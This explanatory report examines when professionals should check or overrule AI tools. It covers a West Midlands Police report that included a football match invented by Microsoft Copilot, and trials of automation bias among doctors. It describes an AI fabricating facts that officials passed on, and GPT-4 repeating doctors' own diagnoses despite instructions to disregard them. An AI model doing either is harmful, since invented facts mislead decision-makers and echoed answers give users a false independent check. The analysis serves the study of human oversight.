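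In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, but the law had not changed by the end of that year. Reform is hard because nearly all evidence now passes through a computer, and few people want a trial about the reliability of every text message. The old wording, "working properly", also fits AI poorly. A chatbot that invents a source has not broken down in the usual sense. It has produced likely words, just as it does when it is right, so the fact that it was working properly is little evidence that its answer is true.

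The lesson of Horizon for officials is to put doubts about a system in writing. A dated report that a tool gave an impossible result could be the evidence a defendant needs years later, if the public body keeps and discloses it.

### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away fans. West Midlands Police had recommended keeping them out, and the city's safety advisory group, a council-run forum that includes the emergency services and the club, had agreed. In a written report supporting its case, the force told the group that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. That match never took place; Microsoft Copilot had generated the false claim.

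Three official documents let readers follow the error. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) is the fullest account. Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, gave his preliminary views in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, traced the search in a letter to the committee (Guildford, 2026). A gold commander sets the strategy for a police operation, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders carry out parts of the plan.

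| Date | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 September 2025 | The intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the result to the silver commander, whose plan then includes it | Guildford |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefs the first gold meeting on the result | Guildford |
| 16 October | After an oral police briefing, the safety group decides to exclude away fans | Cooke |
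| 24 October | The group meets again, with a written police report that includes the false match | Cooke |
| 1 December | The chief constable tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search | Home Affairs Committee |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells MPs that the force does not use AI and blames a Google search | Home Affairs Committee |
| 9 January | He learns about the Copilot search | Guildford |
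| 12 January | He writes to the committee, admits that Copilot was the source and apologises | Home Affairs Committee |

The false output was in the force's hands for seven weeks before it reached the safety group in writing. It would have been easy to check, because any list of past fixtures would have shown that West Ham played Olympiacos on 9 November 2023, in a different competition. The force's dedicated football officer had also run a Google search on the subject, but this evidently did not stop the mistake. The normal system for vetting intelligence did not stop it either, because the force did not use it fully. Cooke found that some of the material in the report had bypassed the dedicated intelligence structure and that the intelligence bronze commander had no part in preparing the report.

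The invented match was also an unremarkable detail, with a competition and a date, and it was not obviously important to the case against the fans. Each person who received it could easily have assumed that the previous one had checked it. Three months before the search, Government Communications had described a very similar hypothetical case, in which an analyst in a hurry copies AI research into a briefing after a quick look for obvious errors, and colleagues then cite it as fact.

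The safety group decided on the ban on 16 October, and the false match did not cause that decision. Cooke found that the oral briefing that day did not contain the errors of the later report, although he thought they would have been in the commanders' minds. But the group's chair had described the meeting on 24 October as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and had asked for robust information, so the false match became part of the case for keeping the ban.

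A more serious problem was the force's account of disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024. The force reported that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had targeted Muslim communities and thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into the water, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot, and this account had been the "tipping point" for the police recommendation.

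AI does not explain all of the errors. The report said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police put the number at 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment of Maccabi fans, meaning that officers gave too much weight to information that fitted what they already believed. They were therefore already inclined to accept some of the false material that Copilot produced.

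The safety group might have caught the errors, since it was outside the force and its chair had asked for a clearer rationale on 9 October. The gold commander replied the next day with a letter that contained more inaccuracies, some from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee. The committee criticised the group for not challenging the evidence, much of which it could have compared with public accounts of Amsterdam. Asking the police for more justification only produced more claims that somebody still had to compare with another source.

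Parliament then waited six weeks after its first question for a correct answer. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the chief constable had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But it understood that people in the force had disclosed the use of AI by 6 January, when he denied its use for the second time. It criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not examining the evidence after MPs asked him about AI in December.

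The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. That may help to explain the silence, since reporting the error would have meant admitting to using a forbidden tool. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban is understandable, but it would not necessarily have prevented this error if the search was already against the rules.

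The inspectorate's final report instead recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks around intelligence that staff have produced with AI, Police Professional reported in September 2026. It also called for new guidance that members of safety groups should declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the material. In Birmingham, if the email of 5 September had been marked "from Copilot, not checked", the silver commander would have had an obvious reason to ask for a fixture list.

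The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales. In August 2026 the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating a senior officer, a member of staff and Guildford for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to help keep it out of briefings. The senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and Guildford may not have scrutinised such an influential document closely enough. The IOPC has not yet made any findings, and will decide at the end of its investigation whether anyone has a case to answer.

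## Why question a tool that is usually right?

West Midlands Police could have discovered that the football match was invented by checking a list of fixtures, which would have done no harm if the match had been real. Other checks are riskier, because a professional who second-guesses a tool that is right 97 times in 100 will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Telling staff to question AI outputs may reduce over-reliance, which is following a tool when it is wrong, but increase under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. The fact that tools make mistakes is therefore not enough to justify the advice.

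### Reasons to check

The best reason is that the professional may have facts that the tool lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment first reported in 2023, tested this with 227 radiologists. They read chest X-rays with the image alone, with an AI tool's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history gave the treating doctor's reason for the X-ray, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results, none of which the AI tool had used. It made the radiologists' diagnoses more accurate on average. (Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accurate" here means closer to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.)

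Decisions about treatment depend even more on such facts. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-centimetre lump found by chance on a lung scan. An immediate biopsy may be right for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may be right for one who does not have long to live. A tool that has only the scan cannot tell these patients apart. The doctor could type in the missing facts, but she must first realise that they matter. Officials are often in the same position. A benefits system may record only that a claimant missed an appointment, when the caseworker knows that the claimant was in hospital that day.

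Checking also matters because a tool's errors repeat. An AI image reader that misses a certain kind of tumour will miss it in every hospital that uses the tool, whereas a radiologist's blind spot affects only her own patients. A second opinion is less of a safeguard if the colleague who gives it relies on the same software. Suppose an AI scribe gets one drug name wrong in every 10,000 notes. Most GPs would never see the error, but a health service that produced five million notes a year would have 500 such errors. If one GP noticed and reported the problem, it could be corrected for everybody.

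An AI tool's flags can be more reliable at one hospital than at another. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites pooled results for tools that look for blood clots in the lungs. These tools flagged 88 per cent of the scans that showed a clot and correctly cleared 86 per cent of those that did not. Suppose two hospitals each run 1,000 scans through a tool with these rates. At the first, 150 scans show a clot, so the tool produces 132 correct flags and 119 false ones. At the second, only 50 show a clot, so it produces 44 correct flags and 133 false ones. A flag is therefore right about half the time at the first hospital and a quarter of the time at the second. A radiologist who moves from the first to the second should trust the tool's flags less.

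A tool's performance can also change without users being told. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* followed GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for 18 months and found that it became significantly better at practice questions for the UK's medical licensing exam. OpenAI updated the model without public disclosure, so a doctor who had tested it in the first month would not have known that her results were out of date. Another update could make some answers worse.

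The remaining reason is that people may want a decision explained. If a claimant loses a benefit and asks why, telling her that the tool is right 97 times in 100 doesn't explain her own case. Someone has to look at the evidence to say what justified the decision, even if the tool is more accurate than any official. But an official can understand and explain a decision without changing it, so the need for reasons supports checking the tool's output much more than overruling it.

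### When overruling does more harm than good

A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows when a checker improves on a tool. The tool gives 1,000 outputs. The person checking them corrects 60 per cent of its errors but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its correct outputs.

| Tool's error rate | Wrong outputs | Errors corrected | Good outputs spoiled | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
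| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 11 more right |
| 3.2% | 32 | 19 | 19 | no change |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 14 more wrong |

When the tool has a 1 per cent error rate, she makes the results worse, even though she leaves 98 per cent of the good outputs alone. Good outputs are so common that the 2 per cent she changes outnumber the errors she catches.

The break-even point follows from three quantities. Call the tool's error rate *e*, the share of errors she catches *c*, and the share of correct outputs she overrules *o*. For each output, checking corrects *c* × *e* errors on average and spoils *o* × (1 − *e*) good outputs. The two are equal when

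*e* = *o* / (*c* + *o*)

With the figures above, the break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2 per cent. Her overruling helps if the tool errs more often than this and does harm if it errs less often.

By the same formula, she would gain more from halving her wrongful overrulings than from becoming much better at spotting errors. Halving them would lower the break-even rate to 1.6 per cent, while catching 90 per cent of errors would lower it only to 2.2 per cent. A GP checking an AI scribe's note was in the room for the consultation, so she will rarely change a true statement into a false one. Leaving aside the time it takes, correcting the note is worthwhile even if the scribe is very accurate. Someone who overrules risk scores on a hunch may wrongly overrule far more than 2 per cent of the good ones.

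So far, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that missing an error does *k* times as much harm as spoiling a good output. The break-even rate becomes *o* / (*kc* + *o*), which falls to about 0.7 per cent when a missed error is five times as bad and 0.3 per cent when it is ten times as bad. The second case might describe an image reader that leaves a tumour unmarked, since a missed tumour can kill, whereas an unnecessary second scan costs some money and causes a week of anxiety. Checking would then be worthwhile even for the tool that errs 1 per cent of the time.

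In other cases, rejecting a correct output does more harm than missing an error. If a doctor rejects a tool's correct recommendation of urgent treatment, the patient may die. When rejecting a correct output is twice as bad as missing an error, the break-even rate rises to about 6 per cent. A hospital might therefore want doctors to overrule reassuring outputs more readily than alarming ones.

Agarwal and colleagues build the same idea into their model of a single diagnosis. A doctor should act when the odds of disease are greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should act whenever the chance of disease is above 10 per cent. Most of the patients she treats at that threshold will be healthy, but she is still right to treat them. Counting how often doctors who overrule a tool "turn out to be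 wrong" can therefore make them look worse than they are.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists as a large American health system introduced an AI tool for lung clots. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged in the first year, but only 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have started checking less carefully, and we cannot tell which from these figures. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all. If their patients were similar, some radiologists must have been trusting the tool too much or too little.

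Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the tool had not flagged. In 54 per cent of those later scans, the radiologist and the tool agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been mistakes, but we can't tell how many from this figure, because treatment may have cleared some of the clots in the meantime and only 3.8 per cent of all patients had a repeat scan. More than 30 per cent of people with an untreated clot die, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those who receive appropriate treatment, so it can make sense to treat someone who probably doesn't have a clot.

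The calculation also leaves out time. At a minute each, 1,000 checks take nearly 17 hours, and at a 5 per cent error rate they produce a net gain of 11 correct results. People may also catch fewer than the assumed 60 per cent of errors, which experiments can test by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice.

### Do people make a good tool worse?

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal JAMA that they do. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that when AI is consistently better than doctors at an intellectual task such as diagnosis, a doctor who corrects it is likely to make the results worse. Khosla's firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is the same as in the bottom row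 of the table.

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, took the opposite view in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He said doctors have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. Perhaps few people would, but their preference does not show whether a doctor or a model would treat them better.

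Several trials have compared doctors, AI, and doctors with AI on the same written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The two groups scored about the same, and GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either. The team's management trial gave 92 doctors cases about treatment and other next steps, where there is often no single right answer. The doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who didn't and about the same as GPT-4 alone, though they took about two minutes longer over each case.

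Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to make doctors and AI work better together by changing how doctors used the tool. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and criticise both. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, took part between December 2024 and January 2025. Forty-three wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI output, and the other 27 saw the output first. Markers who did not know where the answers came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

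| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management (means) | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis (means) | 75% | 82% with AI second, 85% with AI first | 87% |

Everett and colleagues' method clearly seems better than giving doctors a chatbot to use as they like. However, the gain when doctors answered before consulting the AI probably overstates the AI's benefit a little. Those doctors scored 75 per cent on their first answers and 82 per cent after using the AI, but by then they had also considered the case a second time. Thinking again might have helped without any AI, and the trial had no group to test that.

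Neither group of doctors beat GPT-4 working alone. The gap was not statistically significant, but the markers scored only 30 outputs from GPT-4 alone, so the trial cannot establish that the doctors were as good. AI advice also made some answers worse. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's output, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases after they saw it and fell in 8 per cent.

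The tool's second opinion was not fully independent of the doctor's. In a sample of cases where doctors had entered their own answers first, the AI output repeated all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, despite instructions to disregard them. The figure was 3 per cent when GPT-4 was not given them. A doctor who wants an independent check on her diagnosis should probably not enter it first.

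A more recent study found a much larger gap between assisted doctors and the tool. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 250 physicians on writing treatment plans for difficult cases. A specialised AI tool raised their scores by about 13 points out of 100, but the tool's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the assisted physicians. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a technology company. The score measures how fully a plan covers a list of clinical requirements. Doctors may leave out a requirement because they think it is obvious, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean they would treat the patient worse.

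The pattern extends beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from generative AI experiments in 420 papers. They measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared. On this scale, 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. But in experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23.

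*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises that the 2024 results also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time.

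The 2026 averages warrant some caution because AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers, and the results varied widely between experiments. The comparison is also demanding because it picks the winner after the results are in, which a hospital choosing a tool cannot do. But the two meta-analyses share almost no experiments, so it would be surprising if they showed the same pattern by chance.

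Agarwal and colleagues offer the best explanation of how this can happen. Their AI tool was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the tool was confident but reduced accuracy when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions some weight, but too little compared with their own information, a form of under-reliance that economists call automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on how people use AI advice, found the same tendency.

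A doctor who gives good advice too little weight can still benefit from it, because moving halfway towards a better answer is an improvement. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the harm came from a second mistake, which was to treat the prediction as separate evidence when the radiologist and the tool were looking at the same image. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by nine, which makes them even. If the tool then flags the disease only because of the same shadow, the odds should stay even. But if she counts the flag as new evidence, she multiplies by nine again and becomes 90 per cent sure.

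Because the radiologists combined the two kinds of information so badly, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only a minority to a radiologist with AI help. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the team, has turned this into a proposal, reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI would read the cases where it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure. This is a sensible response to the experiment, but it depends on the tool's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy at each hospital, which someone would have to keep testing.

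The trials with written cases are unfair to doctors because everything relevant is already on the page, which leaves them few facts to add. With a real patient, a doctor can notice things the AI was never given, such as that he looks much sicker than his test results suggest, and those facts are the best reason to have her check the AI's output. Models newer than GPT-4 may well beat doctors on written cases by a wider margin, but that would not make up for the missing information.

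A tool can also score well without making patients healthier. Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, makes this point against Emanuel and Khosla in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He cites a 2025 trial of 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, records and treatment plans improved when clinicians had AI help, but treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of cases with it and 2.0 per cent without. Because failures were rare, the trial could have missed a modest effect, and it did not test AI alone. It does show that clinicians' decisions can score better without patients doing better, at least within the trial's 14 days.

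The evidence shows that adding a human does not always make a tool safer. Whether hospitals should remove the human is much less clear, because few of these experiments involved real patients and none of the trials tracked outcomes for patients treated by AI alone.

### Raising a concern instead of overruling

The objection is mainly to people changing good outputs, but a professional can report a suspected fault without changing the output. Suppose the checker in the example is using the tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. She doubts 26 outputs, 6 of which are wrong. If she overrules all 26, she makes the results worse. If she follows the tool and reports her doubts, she spoils none of the 20 good outputs, and the tool's maintainers learn about 6 errors.

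Fewer than one in four of her reports would be right, which would be a poor record for overruling the tool in individual cases but could be quite acceptable for reporting. Someone would have to spend time looking into each mistaken report, but a correct one may fix the same error for every user, such as the drug name that one scribe got wrong 500 times a year.

This is a good but incomplete answer to the objection. It avoids the harm that overruling can do, but it also gives up the benefit, because the six people with wrong outputs still have them. A radiologist who believes the software has missed a tumour cannot just write to the manufacturer and send the patient home.

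She still needs a way to decide when to overrule the tool. The break-even formula suggests overruling it when she can point to a fact it did not have or a plain conflict with the evidence, because she will seldom be wrong in those cases. One doctor in Everett and colleagues' trial noticed that GPT-4 had described a patient as having a fever when his temperature was only 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. Correcting that carried almost no risk. When she has only a feeling that the output is wrong, and the patient can safely wait, she could ask for another test or a second reading from someone who hasn't seen the output. None of these trials tested such a rule, and it would do little to help Lewis, the radiographer in the Professional Standards Authority's example, who saw nothing where the tool flagged a tumour.

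Reports are also easy to handle only in small numbers. If 100 people each checked 1,000 outputs and reported every doubt, they would send about 2,600 reports, of which about 2,000 would be false alarms. The people reading them might soon start skimming and miss real faults, for much the same reason that their colleagues miss errors in AI outputs.

Reporting faults also doesn't save the time it takes to check for them. An organisation that mainly wants to find repeated faults could ask staff to check one output in ten, which would cut the 17 hours in the example to less than two. That might reveal that a scribe confuses two drugs, but it would miss errors in the notes nobody checked, so a doctor who signs every note still has to read them all.

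## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

The break-even calculation assumed a checker who corrects 60 per cent of a tool's errors. Whether clinicians correct that many depends on the task, their experience and how researchers count. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only a fifth of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another, wrong advice turned a pathologist's right answer into a wrong one in 7 per cent of assessments. The 7 per cent looks much more reassuring partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the tool was right.

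### Why people stop checking

The usual explanation starts with limited attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed both automation bias and complacency, which researchers had mostly studied separately, to the way people divide their attention. Complacency means watching a machine too loosely to notice its mistakes. It appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with monitoring the machine. A GP who is listening to a patient, typing and running ten minutes late has little attention left for a risk score that nearly always looks reasonable.

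People also learn to trust a tool from a run of correct outputs. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, they are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI tool's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. If errors came at random at that rate, a pathologist would have almost a one in three chance of reading 50 cases without meeting any. Those 50 correct predictions would give her good reason to trust the tool more, but she would learn little from them about the rare kind of slide on which it fails, and by then she may be looking at every slide less carefully.

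*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to a tool more as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor can check a drug name in an AI scribe's draft in seconds, but a radiologist can verify that a scan is clear only by doing the work the tool was supposed to save.

This may be why the bias is reportedly strongest when an AI tool marks a case as normal. One study tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the tool wrongly marked a cancer as normal, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. That fits the attention account well, because it suggests that many of them barely looked at the tumour, rather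 than examining it and dismissing it.

Language models may make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, points out that the models' fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that they sound just as confident on subjects the user cannot check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluency increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly.

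### What researchers knew before modern AI

In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias, mostly involving software that helps clinicians make decisions. They proposed a strict measure that counts only "negative consultations", cases in which a clinician answered correctly alone, then saw wrong advice and switched to a wrong answer. This excludes mistakes the clinician would have made anyway, which a simple count of wrong decisions would attribute to the software.

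*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review in which clinicians switched from a correct decision to an incorrect one after wrong advice, known as a negative consultation, at rates of 6 to 11 per cent. At least five of the reviewed studies measured this kind of switch. Those studies were published between 1999 and 2006 and mostly involved yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few images.

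Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate, from a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, that wrong advice from such software raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26 per cent. The increase is relative, so if clinicians got 20 cases in 100 wrong without the software, they would get about 25 wrong with faulty advice. The problem therefore already existed, though it was not enormous, when radiologists began to work with modern image readers.

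### Radiologists given false suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, produced much starker figures. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

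| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. A hospital therefore can't rely on a senior colleague to catch all of the tool's errors.

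The table exaggerates the harm, though. The researchers did not test how well the radiologists would have done without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. If the inexperienced ones would have rated 60 per cent correctly by themselves, good suggestions added 20 points and bad ones took away 40. The 60-point gap in the table would then overstate the damage by half. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, since the scale has several steps and some mistakes matter much more than others.

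Another simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals, did include a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, because a probability above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold.

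Later work also suggests that training offers some protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, the odds of automation bias were about 90 per cent lower among residents at the higher of two levels of radiological training. The analysis included only 20 residents, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. The residents also read written descriptions of scans instead of the scans themselves, so they could not use much of their skill at interpreting images.

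### Doctors who had taken a course in AI

Junior doctors can get training in AI much faster than they can gain twenty years of experience. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

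In a study run between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Alongside their usual reference sources, they could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers gave 22 doctors error-free recommendations and gave the other 22 a set with errors inserted into three of the six. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

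The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

These averages understate the effect of the faulty advice because they include three cases where the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given faulty advice would have scored about 28 points lower, on average, on the other three. Some of them may not have seen the errors, since only about 70 per cent of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

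The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because all the doctors had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors who got three bad recommendations and three good ones did worse than they would have without AI.

### When the advice comes with sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) recorded each doctor's unaided answer first and used real mistakes made by an AI tool. The German-led team built a tool called CORA to answer questions about skin disease. It searches guidelines and textbooks, passes the most relevant extracts to a language model, and returns an answer with the extracts that the model cited.

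Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone and then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They rated whether each source supported that answer, regardless of whether they agreed with it, and then kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Nobody reconsidered a question without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again, as in Everett and colleagues' trial.

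Chanda and colleagues then separated two kinds of good judgement, which can be called adoption and resistance. Adoption is how often doctors took good advice when they needed it. In 171 decisions, the doctor's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right. The doctor switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these, or 64 per cent.

Resistance is how often doctors kept a correct first answer when CORA's answer was wrong. They did so in 31 of 48 such decisions, or 65 per cent. A doctor who always deferred to CORA would score 100 per cent on adoption but zero on resistance, while one with perfect judgement would score 100 per cent on both.

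Both scores changed dramatically with the doctor's view of the sources.

| Doctor's view of CORA's sources | Adoption of correct advice | Resistance to incorrect advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. No source could really have supported a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can be on the right subject without containing the fact that settles the question. For example, a tool asked which treatment to try first for a rash might pick the wrong cream and cite a guideline extract that mentions it. If the extract contains no recommendation to try that cream first, it doesn't support the answer, but a doctor who sees the right disease and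 a familiar drug may feel that she has checked.

This association may not mean that citations change doctors' minds. Doctors rated the sources themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and their ratings determined which row of the table each decision fell into. A doctor who already found the answer persuasive might have rated its source generously and then switched, even if the source had no influence on her. The 35 per cent is also based on only 23 decisions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 per cent. To find out whether citations change doctors' minds, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations.

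These doctors followed CORA too often when it was wrong, but they also rejected too many of its correct answers, so simply resisting it more was not the solution. When a source seemed supportive, they gained 93 right answers by following CORA and lost 15. When no source seemed supportive, they lost only 2, but they gained only 17 and turned down 33 correct answers. Based on the published counts, a doctor who always accepted CORA's answer would have been right 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 82.6 per cent that the doctors achieved.

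Doctors changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but CORA's errors can account for only 17 of those changes. In the other six, the doctor seems to have abandoned a right answer that CORA also gave. Those changes may have been slips or mistaken second thoughts, but they were not deference to a wrong output.

A better model would make fewer mistakes for doctors to follow. The team used Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers. In a separate test on a larger set of questions, CORA scored 93 per cent with GPT-5. That score does not show how doctors would treat the remaining 7 per cent of answers, which might come with equally convincing sources. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues studied another kind of support, visual explanations, and found that they did not remove the harm from systematically biased AI recommendations.

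### Pathologists and a number on the screen

Doctors answering a multiple-choice question can only keep their answer or change it, but when they estimate a number, they can also move part of the way towards the AI tool's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues studied this by asking 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need that figure because a genetic test can fail if the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

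Each participant made estimates from 20 images alone and, two weeks later, from the same 20 with an AI tool's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The researchers used a working tool and did not plant any errors. The tool was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many came from collections it had not been trained on.

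For their main count, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, a participant switched to the tool's side of that threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and creating one in 38. Those 38 are negative consultations in Goddard's sense and make up 6.8 per cent of the assisted assessments, close to the bottom of her 6 to 11 per cent range.

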